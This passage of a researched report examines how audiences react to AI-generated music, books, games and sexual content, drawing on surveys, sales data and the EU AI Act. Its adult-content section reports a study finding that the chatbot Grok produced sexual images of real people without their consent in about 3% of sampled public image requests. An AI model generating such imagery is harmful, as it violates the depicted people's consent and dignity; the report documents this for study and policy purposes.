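The low share of streams is also a poor measure of tolerance. Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so listeners mostly have to find them on their own. The streams include older music, whereas the uploads are all new, and most new songs by unknown human musicians get few plays too. A fair comparison would require recommending new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human artists equally often, and counting how many listeners finish each one.

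Deezer said in October that it would soon let users exclude AI music from their search results. In its latest survey, 41% of people who stream music said they wanted a filter like this. The share of users who switch it on should help show how many want to avoid AI music, but a low figure wouldn't prove that users like it, because many people never change their settings.

Most listeners don't know how much AI-generated music they already have. Among people who stream music, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one. The two figures come from different groups of people, and one track among a thousand would be enough to count. Still, many of the new subscribers had presumably saved a song because they liked it, without knowing it was AI-generated.

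Deezer's best-known result is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. In October 2025, Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were. The third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

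Presumably a single wrong answer counted as failure. If so, someone guessing at random would get all three tracks right one time in eight, so about 12% should have passed by luck. Only 3% did, so something about these tracks must have misled most listeners. Perhaps they took the AI tracks for human ones, or a 55-year-old recording sounded strange to them. Three tracks are too few to show how often people would be wrong about AI music in general. Deezer also sells its detection tool to other companies, so it has an interest in AI music seeming hard to detect.

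### When listeners found out about The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 as a 1970s-style rock band, with pictures of its four supposed members. It reached 300,000 monthly listeners in a couple of weeks. Then people on social media began warning that the band might be AI-generated, and about a week later it had more than 550,000 monthly listeners, according to BGR's *An AI-Generated Rock Band Topped 500,000 Listeners On Spotify*. The Jerusalem Post puts the audience at around a million before people learned that the band was AI-generated.

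In July, the people behind the band changed its profile to call it a "synthetic music project". Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* reports that they released a third album the same month and that the band's most popular song, "Dust on the Wind", had nearly 2 million streams at the time. By mid-September the song had passed 3 million, according to UPM (2025).

Exposure clearly didn't end the listening, but the million monthly listeners didn't necessarily accept an AI band, since playing one song is enough to be counted. Many probably played one because they had read the news, and 61% of people in Deezer's 2026 survey said they would listen to AI music at least once out of curiosity. The band's best-known song gained only about a million plays over about two months, which is low for a band with a million monthly listeners and suggests that few people were playing it repeatedly or that the audience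 had shrunk. Louder points out that listener counts are easy to manipulate, and doubts that many people had heard of the band before the story broke. Plays per listener six months later would be a much better measure of whether anybody became a fan.

Spotify did not remove the band. The company told the US broadcaster NPR that it doesn't police the tools artists use, but does act against deception and impersonation (Michigan Public, 2025). In 2023, it had removed a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, after their record company complained about copyright. Listeners seem to make a similar distinction. In the Luminate research, people were especially negative about new AI songs in the style or sound of an existing artist (Michigan Public, 2026).

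Xania Monet and Breaking Rust provide better evidence of tolerance, because both acts have reached the Billboard charts while being openly AI-made. Monet is an invented singer, but her lyrics come from Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses the music generator Suno to turn her words into R&B songs. Because Jones's poems don't depend on the model, some fans may feel that they are listening to a person who uses an AI-generated voice rather than to a machine.

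### How readers come to suspect a book

Few books carry an AI label, so readers have to judge for themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the Amazon study mentioned earlier, examines how they do this, using 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling non-fiction books on subjects from gardening to computer security. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (about 4%) as accusing the book of being AI-written, but two of those contained no such accusation.

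Of the remaining 36 reviewers, eight relied mainly on the style of the prose, such as a fondness for dashes. Seven said the content was shallow, and seven gave no reason at all. Four complained of bad writing and two of factual errors, and one thought the book didn't sound like its author, Martha Stewart. Only seven had concrete evidence. Four of them pointed to visible traces of AI, such as a figure in a colouring book that looked like a carrot, and three couldn't find any sign that the author existed.

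Suspicion was concentrated in a few subjects. Of 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI, 13 made the accusation, all against the same three titles. In every other subject, fewer than 6% of critical reviews did. Gardening came second, partly because of a herb guide with photographs of the wrong plants, a serious error if readers plan to eat the herbs.

Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Their reviewers used "AI" much as some people use "slop", to mean that the writing was generic. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more than other critics about thin content and poor presentation, and 68% of them gave one star, compared with 50% of the others.

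The accusations don't seem to have hurt the books' ratings or sales. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, which drew the most, averaged 4.1 stars across more than 4,600 reviews, even though half of the critical reviews in the sample accused it of being AI-written. Books that attracted suspicion had a median sales rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

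But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that sold badly because readers suspected AI wrote it. It therefore can't show that such suspicion is harmless. It also covers only non-fiction. Readers of novels may care more about who wrote a book than people who just want advice that works, such as how to get rid of slugs.

### A human author or a good book?

People may prefer human-made work because they value human authorship in itself, as the earlier experiments on original paintings suggest, or because they see it as a sign of quality. Better AI models would help sellers win over the second kind of customer but not the first.

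The Amazon reviews support the second reading. Hardly any reviewers objected to AI alone, and those who accused a writer of using it usually also made a complaint that would have been fair about a human author. Readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment also seem to have cared mainly about the story. They rated it lower when it carried an AI label, but offered about as much to finish reading it.

Experiments with labels appear to favour the first. Music Business Worldwide describes research from Stanford University and Reed College in which people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a human had composed it. In the University of Florida's label-swapping study, readers who believed a story was AI-generated were less absorbed in it and found more to disagree with, according to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'*. The work was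 the same under both labels, which may suggest that quality didn't matter.

Labeling a work as AI-generated can lower its rating because people value human authors or because they expect less of machines, and a lower rating alone doesn't show which. Someone who expects AI music to be bad will listen less carefully and notice more faults, just as people may enjoy a wine less if they think it was cheap. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people rate a song before learning who made it. Listeners who only wanted a good song would then have little reason to change their minds about playing it again.

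YouGov's poll gives the strongest support for the first reading. Adding a human scriptwriter to an otherwise AI-generated film raised the share who found it acceptable from 18% to 33%. People objected more to an AI script than to AI pictures and sound, even though visual quality is the more obvious weakness of AI films, as *Run to the West* showed. They may expect a human script to be better, but they also seem to want the film's meaning to come from a person. Deloitte's finding that 81% opposed replacing prominent actors is also hard to explain by quality alone, since people go to films partly to see a particular star.

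Quality and authorship probably both explain consumers' reactions, but for different works. Quality explains most of the evidence on guidebooks and visual effects. It may also explain the evidence on background music, although most people who play AI tracks in the background don't seem to know that the tracks are AI-generated. Authorship matters more for scripts, lead performances and anything people buy for the name on it. Rampe's complaint about the animation in *Ice Cream Man* involves both. He found the animation repetitive, which a better model could fix, but he also felt it was "trying to emulate something as opposed to being it".

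A publisher of AI-generated gardening guides can do a lot to reduce readers' suspicion by hiring a plant expert to check them. The producers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, have a harder problem, because a more lifelike face won't win over viewers who want to watch a person.

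## Video games

Video game players have enjoyed levels generated by programs for decades, but many now reject art and writing from generative models. In both cases, a program does work that a person could have done. Large games also have scripts, music, pictures and voice performances, so players might judge AI much as filmgoers do.

### Why players accept computer-generated levels

In procedural generation, a program builds part of a game, such as a dungeon or a planet, from random numbers and rules that the designers wrote. One rule might be that every locked door needs a key the player can reach. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) traces the method back to *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984), which fitted large, varied worlds into very little memory.

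When *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion procedurally generated planets, players found the landscapes repetitive, and the term "procedural generation" came to suggest something empty and soulless. The developers kept improving the game for years, and in 2025 it won Best Ongoing Game at The Game Awards for the second time.

Players may not come to accept generative AI as they did procedural generation, which gives them something they want, a new dungeon every time they start again, that no team could draw by hand. In a survey by the researcher Michael Cook, the words that players most often associated with procedural generation included "random", "infinite" and "replayability", which all describe what playing is like. An AI-generated portrait of an innkeeper looks the same on every visit, and it mainly benefits the studio, which didn't have to pay an illustrator. Procedural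 generation also rarely provokes the complaint that a company trained a model on artists' work without permission, because the designers write the rules themselves.

In an earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, people played short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without knowing whether a person or AI had made them. They were barely better than chance at telling AI-made levels from human-made ones, but they rated the levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun and more frustrating. Some may have enjoyed a level less because they suspected AI, while others may have blamed AI for a level they hadn't enjoyed.

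### What gamers say about generative AI

Quantic Foundry surveyed 1,799 gamers between October and December 2025. Of these, 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer available. For comparison, 79% of the firm's respondents in 2024 were negative about games based on blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

Respondents objected most to AI-generated artwork, music, sound effects and dialogue. They were more open to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to how well someone plays: 26% were positive, 24% were neutral and half were against it. Games have adjusted their difficulty with simpler programs for years, so some people were presumably reacting to the words "Gen AI" more than to the feature.

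Players who care about levelling up and getting stronger equipment (power) were slightly more favourable than others, with a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those who care about story or about customizing their characters were slightly less favourable (−0.12 for each). These links are real but weak. Interest in power accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes (the correlation squared), and the other two for about 1% each. A studio making a game about levelling up therefore can't assume its audience will be tolerant.

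Attitudes also seem to have become more negative. In 2024, 46% of respondents were negative about "AI-generated quests/dialogue". A year later, 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue. Some of the rise may come from the change in the questions. The 2024 survey listed AI quests and dialogue among many other game features, while the later questions were specifically about generative AI, which may have reminded respondents of the wider debate about it.

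The sample was self-selected, so 85% is an unreliable estimate for gamers in general. The contrast between artwork and difficulty adjustment is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

### Steam's disclosure rule

Steam, Valve's PC games store, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose their use of generative AI. They must describe how they used it and distinguish content generated in advance from content the game generates during play. The description appears on the game's store page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). About 60% of the disclosures at that time concerned visual material such as characters and backgrounds.

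Valve narrowed its disclosure rule in January 2026. Developers now have to disclose AI-generated content that ships with the game, but not AI tools used only behind the scenes. Bazzaz and Cooper attribute the change to a backlash from developers. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, had argued that AI labels "make no sense" because nearly all future games will involve AI. But *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March survey in which 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, though nearly half disagreed with Valve about what developers should have to disclose.

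The narrower rule hasn't ended arguments about behind-the-scenes use. In June 2026, players noticed an AI disclosure on the Steam page for a remake of the first *Tomb Raider*. According to Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026), it described AI-assisted tools that had supported "some early exploration" and temporary work. If none of that work ends up in the finished game, the narrowed rule doesn't seem to require a disclosure. The developer, Crystal Dynamics, may have included it as a precaution, but it still caused a row.

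The share of new Steam games with a disclosure has grown quickly:

- In January 2024, it was 1.7%.
- In 2025, it was about one in five, according to Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*.
- In one week of June 2026, it was 120 of 338 games, or 36%, by a hand count in PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*.
- In October 2026, it was 49.9%, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026).

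In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked all 53,597 games released on the platform between July 2023 and July 2026, and projected that the share of new releases disclosing AI use would reach about half in 2027 or 2028.

Part of the growth may reflect better compliance. Using archived store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning AI games had added their disclosure after release, often around the time of the January 2026 change. Other developers presumably still disclose nothing. Any comparison based on disclosures therefore counts some AI-assisted games as games made without AI, which makes the two kinds of games look more alike than they are.

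### Do games that disclose AI sell worse?

On average they do, but it is hard to find out why. The best-known estimate comes from *AI in Games* by Burton (2025), head of data at the analytics company Game Oracle. It compares the number of reviews a game would get if its developer used AI with the number the same game would get without it.

He used reviews because only the developer knows how many copies a game has sold. Reviews tend to rise with sales, and fragwyz uses a rule of thumb of 30 copies per review. The exact ratio doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for games with and without AI content, but it may differ. AI games could look more popular than they are if AI art annoys buyers into writing reviews. They could also look less popular than they are if people who enjoy them are embarrassed to recommend them in public.

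Burton excluded spam games and counted the first-month reviews of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. According to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*, games with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews and games without one averaged seven. By the rule of thumb of 30 copies per review, that is about 120 copies compared with 210. Among games with a disclosure, 19.8% received no reviews, compared with 15.2% of those without one.

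Beginners may both use AI more and sell less, which could explain these raw figures. Burton therefore adjusted for whether the game had a publisher, how experienced the developer was, the type of game and when it came out. After this adjustment, games that disclosed AI had about 53% fewer reviews than comparable games that didn't.

The adjustment widened the gap, since four reviews is only 43% fewer than seven. The two figures may use different kinds of average, but if they are comparable, inexperience and the lack of a publisher don't explain why AI games do worse.

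However, Burton couldn't adjust for budget, marketing or how good the games are. Suppose two people each release a first horror game without a publisher. One spent two years on it and paid for an illustrator and a trailer. The other made it over three weekends with AI-generated art. The second game would probably have sold badly with hand-drawn art too. Some AI games on Steam plainly never had much chance of selling well, such as a $100 visual novel in which every image is AI-generated.

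Burton also calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, it would have to both multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and reduce reviews by 22%. But a 22% reduction couldn't explain the full 53% gap, even if it affected every AI game and no others, so the figures may instead describe what it would take to make the result statistically insignificant. Either way, a tight budget could easily have effects that large, because a studio with no money has a good reason to use AI art and can't afford to advertise.

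Game Oracle concluded that AI makes no difference to low-quality games but is "catastrophic" for good studios, with losses of 40% to 60%, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*. This could be because people expect more of well-known studios, or because games that would have sold very few copies anyway have few sales to lose. Established studios that turn to AI art may also already be in financial trouble. The reported losses are hard to reconcile with the overall estimate, since an average that includes many games with no loss should be well below the loss among good studios. The direction of the pattern therefore seems more reliable than the percentages.

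Burton's question covers every effect of using AI, including any harm to the game itself, so even a perfect version of this study would not measure the disclosure penalty. If AI voices make a game worse and it sells less for that reason, his 53% includes that loss, although hiding the label wouldn't recover it. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the term "AI stigma". Valve could measure the label's effect by making the disclosure more prominent for a random half of a store page's visitors and comparing how many in each half buy the game.

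AI games also did worse in the blogger's data, by a similar amount. Among games released in the same month, those with an AI disclosure were only about 55% as likely to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales. That ratio hadn't improved in two years, but it apparently hadn't got much worse either, while opinion in Quantic Foundry's surveys turned sharply against AI. If dislike of AI were the main reason for the gap, the gap should have widened. Better models may have offset the growing hostility, but it seems at least as likely that most of the gap had other causes.

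The same blogger compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games with those of 400 flops. Of the flops, 72% mentioned AI-generated images, compared with 57% of the successes. The successes were three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% vs. 8%) and translation (18% vs. 6%). These differences suggest that many of the flops were small projects that relied on generated pictures. They don't show that AI voices help sales, because bigger games have more lines to record and more languages to cover. Kano (2026), in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, similarly suggests that many of the disclosing games in a November 2026 analysis of Steam sales were on course to fail from the start.

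### A gap in review scores that means very little

In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) compared player reviews of games with and without an AI disclosure. The median game with a disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, and the median game without one had 97.8%. The 11.9-point gap is far too large to be chance, but Madanamootoo and Alla say it can't be interpreted as an effect of disclosure or of quality.

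The comparison group looks like a list of favourites. All 54 of its games had at least 80% positive reviews, which isn't true of ordinary games on Steam. The AI games could therefore compare badly with this group even if they were no worse than ordinary games.

Among games with at least 100 reviews, Game Oracle found that AI games scored 84.6% and other games 88.3%, a gap of only 3.7 points. The two studies' scores are nearly the same for AI games but differ by almost ten points for other games, so most of the 11.9-point gap seems to come from the choice of comparison games.

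Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools for planning games, and so has an interest in AI games doing well. The paper plays down a result that would hurt that business, but its reason for doing so is sound. Its other claim, that players accept AI games at about the usual rate for independent games, needs just as much caution, because the AI games were also a selected group. The data included only those that had attracted a fair number of reviews.

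### What players object to and what they forgive

Bazzaz and Cooper compared 166,745 English-language reviews of games that disclosed generative AI with 341,447 reviews of games that players had tagged as procedurally generated. The table gives the share of reviews that recommended the game.

| Reviews included | Procedural generation | Generative AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
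| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access (on sale before it is finished) | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Full release | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Action games | 87.8% | 60.3% | 27.5 |
| Simulation games | 75.4% | 73.8% | 1.6 |

The gap depends on the kind of game. The result for free games is surprising, since players who paid nothing have less to complain about. A few heavily reviewed free games might explain it. In the study's breakdown by genre, AI games listed under "free-to-play" did slightly better than procedural ones.

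Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding all the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the share recommending AI games from 68.4% to only about 69.3%, so open complaints about AI explain about one point of the 17.9-point gap. The rest must come from reviewers who disliked what AI had produced without mentioning AI, or from differences between the games unrelated to AI.

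Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that mentioned AI to learn what the complaints were about. They chose a sample that was 70% negative, so the sample shows the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

Many reviewers objected to careless work, such as extra fingers, tattoos that changed between pictures, flat voices and translations that nobody seemed to have checked. One wasn't against AI assistance but complained that "nobody touched up the AI generated art to make it make sense". Some reviewers who had spotted several AI-generated pictures began to doubt the music and writing too, including parts that people may have made.

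Others objected to the use of AI regardless of quality. One reviewer called a game "so close to being a perfect 100/100" but refused to recommend it because some of the scenery used AI artwork. The reviewer enjoyed the game and was protesting the use of AI, so a developer who read the review as a complaint about quality would fix the wrong thing.

Players also resented it when developers disclosed too little about their use of AI. One developer said that AI had provided only references and inspiration, but a reviewer found three-fingered hands in the game. Another reviewer used archived web pages to disprove a developer's claim to have always been open about AI.

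Reviewers forgave AI when it improved something people had made, such as when a developer used it to sharpen the original artwork of an old game. Some also excused AI pictures in early access games because they understood that an artist would replace them. A few complained that a developer hadn't used AI to fix a bad translation.

They were warmest about games that would be impossible without AI. In one, the player has to tell stories to an arrogant king, and a language model voices the king's insults. In Quantic Foundry's survey, 83% were negative about AI dialogue, but respondents were probably imagining a model in place of a writer, whereas people who buy a game about talking to an AI have chosen it for that reason.

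Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked with criticism of AI, such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "lazy". The rate was 22.3% for games with a disclosure and 17.2% for games without one. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher for games with a disclosure, partly because only 19 games without one had enough negative reviews to include. Players also called games lazy long before generative AI, so the 17.2% may include criticism unrelated to it. The study isn't independent of Madanamootoo and Alla's, which took its groups of games from the same data.

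### Hits, withdrawn awards and a cancelled game

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated placeholder images that the studio soon replaced. It had sold about five million copies by October and won Game of the Year at The Game Awards in December. Later that month, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from it, including their own Game of the Year, because their rules excluded games made with generative AI. *Crimson Desert*, which also used AI-generated placeholders, sold millions of copies in 2026, according to PC Gamer.

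These sales show that a very good game can sell well despite a small amount of AI. They are weaker evidence that players tolerate AI, because many buyers won't have heard about the placeholders and few can have noticed them. *The Finals* is a better example, since Game Oracle describes it as a hugely successful game that used AI extensively. But it is free, so players can try it even if they are unsure about the AI.

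The publisher Running With Scissors announced *Postal: Bullet Paradise* in early December 2025 and cancelled it within days, after players accused the outside studio developing it of using generative AI. The publisher was reacting to the loudest fans of a long-running series, and there is no way to know how many other people would have bought the game. A PC Gamer writer felt that people had talked more about the developer's use of AI than about anything in the new *Crazy Taxi* itself. This is bad publicity, but there are no sales figures yet to show whether players stayed away.

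## Adult content

Some people buy a game because a language model talks back to them, and some adults want an erotic chatbot for the same reason. Public debate often lumps that chatbot together with fake nude pictures of real people, although the two have little in common. AI-generated sexual content covers at least four different things:

| Content | Does it show a real person? | Has that person agreed? | What people argue about |
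|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of invented adults | No | Nobody to ask | Performers' jobs, and whose pictures trained the model |
| A digital replica licensed by a performer | Yes | Yes | What the licence covers, and what customers know |
| Sexual images of a real person made without permission | Yes | No | How to stop them |
| Sexual chat with an AI character | Usually not | Usually nobody to ask | Emotional attachment, and keeping minors out |

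Sexual material involving minors is illegal and has no place among these uses.

### Images made without consent

Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Participants read a short description of "deepfake pornography", meaning realistic fake pornography of real people, and rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The average rating was above zero for every act in every country.

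Sharing a fake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Fame made almost no difference. Paying for a fake of a celebrity scored 0.03 points lower than paying for one of an ordinary person. Participants also rejected the idea that people shouldn't get upset about such videos of themselves. Average agreement ranged from 1.4 to 1.8 across the ten countries, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

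In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Each person rated three of 18 scenarios, which varied in who made the video (a partner or a stranger), what it showed the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and why it was made (entertainment, sexual pleasure or harm).

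In the median scenario, about 90% of respondents found making the video unacceptable, and 94% found sharing it unacceptable. Even the most tolerated sexual video, which a partner made for their own pleasure, was unacceptable to 82%. Only 32% objected when a partner made a video of them playing a sport for entertainment. With about 50 ratings per scenario, the 82% and 32% figures could each be off by ten points or more, but the gap between them is 50 points.

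The most common reason for objecting was lack of consent. One respondent wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me". But most people didn't object to the sports video, which was also made without consent, so lack of consent alone doesn't explain the reaction. Consent seems to matter most when the content is sexual.

Neither survey included a video whose subject had agreed to it, so neither can show directly how much consent would help. Two older studies provide some evidence. In one, described by Brigham and colleagues, labelling videos as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual videos but not in sexual ones. If people mainly feared that viewers would be fooled, the label should have helped in both cases. In the other, described by Umbach and colleagues, Chinese users who knew about deepfakes found them more acceptable when the people shown had agreed and nobody was deceived.

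Participants in the ten-country survey rated sharing a real intimate image without consent 0.27 points worse than sharing a fake one, but they thought both should be crimes. Unlike most AI-generated content that people object to, such images don't become acceptable when a company improves their quality or labels them.

Both studies also found that people are more lenient towards viewers, perhaps because a viewer seems less responsible for a video that already exists. Participants in the ten-country survey were least inclined to criminalize viewing, and in the median American scenario only 53% found it unacceptable to seek out the video. A platform therefore can't count on social disapproval to keep the audience small.

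### The appeal of a real person

Customers may care whether the person in a picture exists even when nobody's consent is at issue. Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Real is the new sexy* with photographs of models in underwear or swimwear. All the photographs were real, so only people's beliefs about them varied.

In the first experiment, 57 people were told that some of the 60 pictures they would see were AI-generated, and they rated each picture for how arousing it was and how real it seemed. They rated the pictures that seemed more real as more arousing. Believing that the person is real may add to the appeal, or people may assume that an appealing picture is real, as with the online art quiz.

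The second experiment separated these explanations by telling 108 people which pictures were supposedly real and which were AI-generated. In the main statistical result, describing a picture as AI-generated lowered reported arousal by about 8%. One table shows averages in the opposite direction. Its labels are probably swapped, because the text and the abstract agree with each other, but the discrepancy is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

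People's general attitude to AI did not significantly change the effect, so it doesn't seem to be a protest against the technology. Marini and colleagues suggest that a real person is more appealing because the viewer could, in principle, form a connection with them. Another possibility is that artificial people seem slightly eerie.

The participants came from the researchers' own contacts and academic mailing lists, and were mostly young. The analysis included only those who chose pictures of the opposite sex. The pictures were much milder than most of what the adult industry sells, and nobody had to pay for them. As in Abel and Johnson's story experiment, lower ratings may not mean that people would pay much less.

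Marini and colleagues think most sex industry jobs are unlikely to go to digital people, as long as customers can reliably tell which pictures are real. That seems optimistic, because a generated picture that is 8% less appealing but costs almost nothing could still take a lot of business from a photograph that someone has to pose for. Easterbrook-Smith (2025) notes in *Porn Studies* that people disagree about whether generative AI threatens the industry.

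Performers on subscription sites may be better protected from AI competition, because many of their customers pay for contact with a particular person as well as for pictures. The adult performer Laura Lux, whom Marini and colleagues quote, wrote in 2023 that an AI character would never be as interesting as a woman the viewer subscribes to, however perfect it looked. She has an interest in this being true, but the experiments give it some support, as does the fact that people on a Reddit forum for amateur pictures have adopted ways to verify their identity.

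Suppose a subscriber pays $15 a month for a performer's pictures and another $5 for a personal reply that asks about his new job. If a chatbot wrote the reply, he has lost most of what the $5 was for, even if the message was charming. The performer's consent to the arrangement means that nobody has wronged her, but the customer still thought he was buying a reply from her.

The performer therefore has to agree to what a licensed replica does, and the customer has to know that it is a replica. The second condition is partly a legal requirement in the EU, where chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

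Sales of openly labelled replicas are hard to predict because the experiments tested only real photographs and invented models. A replica falls between the two, since it shows a real person, whom the customer may already like, in a scene that never took place. A performer could test demand by selling labelled replicas and real photographs of herself at the same price and checking which kind subscribers buy again.

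### How many people use it

In the 2023 survey, 6.2% of adults said they had viewed deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% had viewed it of ordinary people. The researchers asked only the 28% who knew at least a little about the subject, so the celebrity figure was about 22% of those asked. The true figures may be higher, because some people wouldn't admit to it and others may have taken a fake for a real recording. About 1% said they had made such a video.

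Estimates of how many people are victims of deepfake abuse depend heavily on the definition. Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% of adults reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them. In a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, cited by Marini and colleagues, the rate of deepfake-based abuse was roughly 14%. The countries and years differ, but much of the gap may come from the questions, since the lower figure counts only videos that the victims themselves identified as deepfakes.

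In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents in several countries reported some form of sexual abuse involving images, such as threats to share them. Digitally altered images were the least common form, but people can't report images they don't know exist, and someone can be faked without having posed for a picture.

The ten leading "nudification" sites, which produce fake nudes of real people, drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including over six million from the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes these numbers to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Visits overstate the number of users, because someone who returns every day counts about 30 times in a month, and someone who leaves at once also counts. Even so, the total is too large for use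 of these sites to be rare.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined public image requests to the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Of 50,041 public conversations in which Grok generated images, 1,526 (3.05%) were likely cases of a user requesting and receiving sexual imagery of a real person without that person's consent. In 57 of these, users claimed to be the person shown, so they may have consented. Excluding those 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

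The researchers checked by hand only the 2,643 conversations their software had flagged, so they would have missed any case the software overlooked. The data also don't include private requests. People may well ask for more in private, where neither the person depicted nor anyone else can see them.

These figures all concern abuse and don't show how many adults pay for pictures of invented people or for erotic chat. The companies that sell those products know how many customers come back, but outsiders often have only the numbers the companies publish. The share of paying customers who renew would be a better measure of tolerance than the total number of registered users.

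### OpenAI's plan for erotic chat

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He told critics that the company wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) bases this account on a Financial Times report.

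OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on its plan for an NSFW chatbot, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in September that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

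We can learn little from this episode about what customers would accept, because they never got to try the product. The people who stopped it were mostly insiders, and their worries had nothing to do with using people's likenesses without consent. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) lists unhealthy attachment and the risk that failed age checks would expose millions of minors to explicit content. Millions is plausible for a very popular service. If 20 million minors used one and its age check wrongly passed one in ten, two million would get access.

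Attachment makes it harder to treat tolerance as a sign that a product is harmless. The users most attached to an erotic chatbot are likely to be the most satisfied, at least for a while, and they would look like its best customers in any record of time or money spent.

### What the law prohibits

By early 2024, it was a crime in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, even if the images were digitally altered. Most of the ten countries in the 2023 survey had no such protection. People in countries with specific laws still reported making deepfakes and being victims of them, so Umbach and colleagues doubted that laws alone deter people.

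The EU has since banned the "nudifier" apps themselves. Lawmakers agreed on the ban after outrage over nudes Grok had produced of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company breaks the rule if its system is intended for this purpose, or if such content is a foreseeable result that users can easily reproduce and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator is therefore not illegal just because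 one determined user got past good protections. The Act separately bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban separates acceptable from unacceptable content much as survey respondents did. It doesn't cover erotic text chat, or pictures of invented adults, because these show no identifiable person. But a company presumably can't avoid the ban by calling a picture fictional if the picture closely resembles someone real. A performer can license a replica, but the consent must be specific to the material being generated, so an old contract for a photo shoot is unlikely to be enough. The ban is narrower than public opinion in one respect, because it applies only to realistic material, whereas labelling a sexual video as fake didn't make people think it was less harmful.

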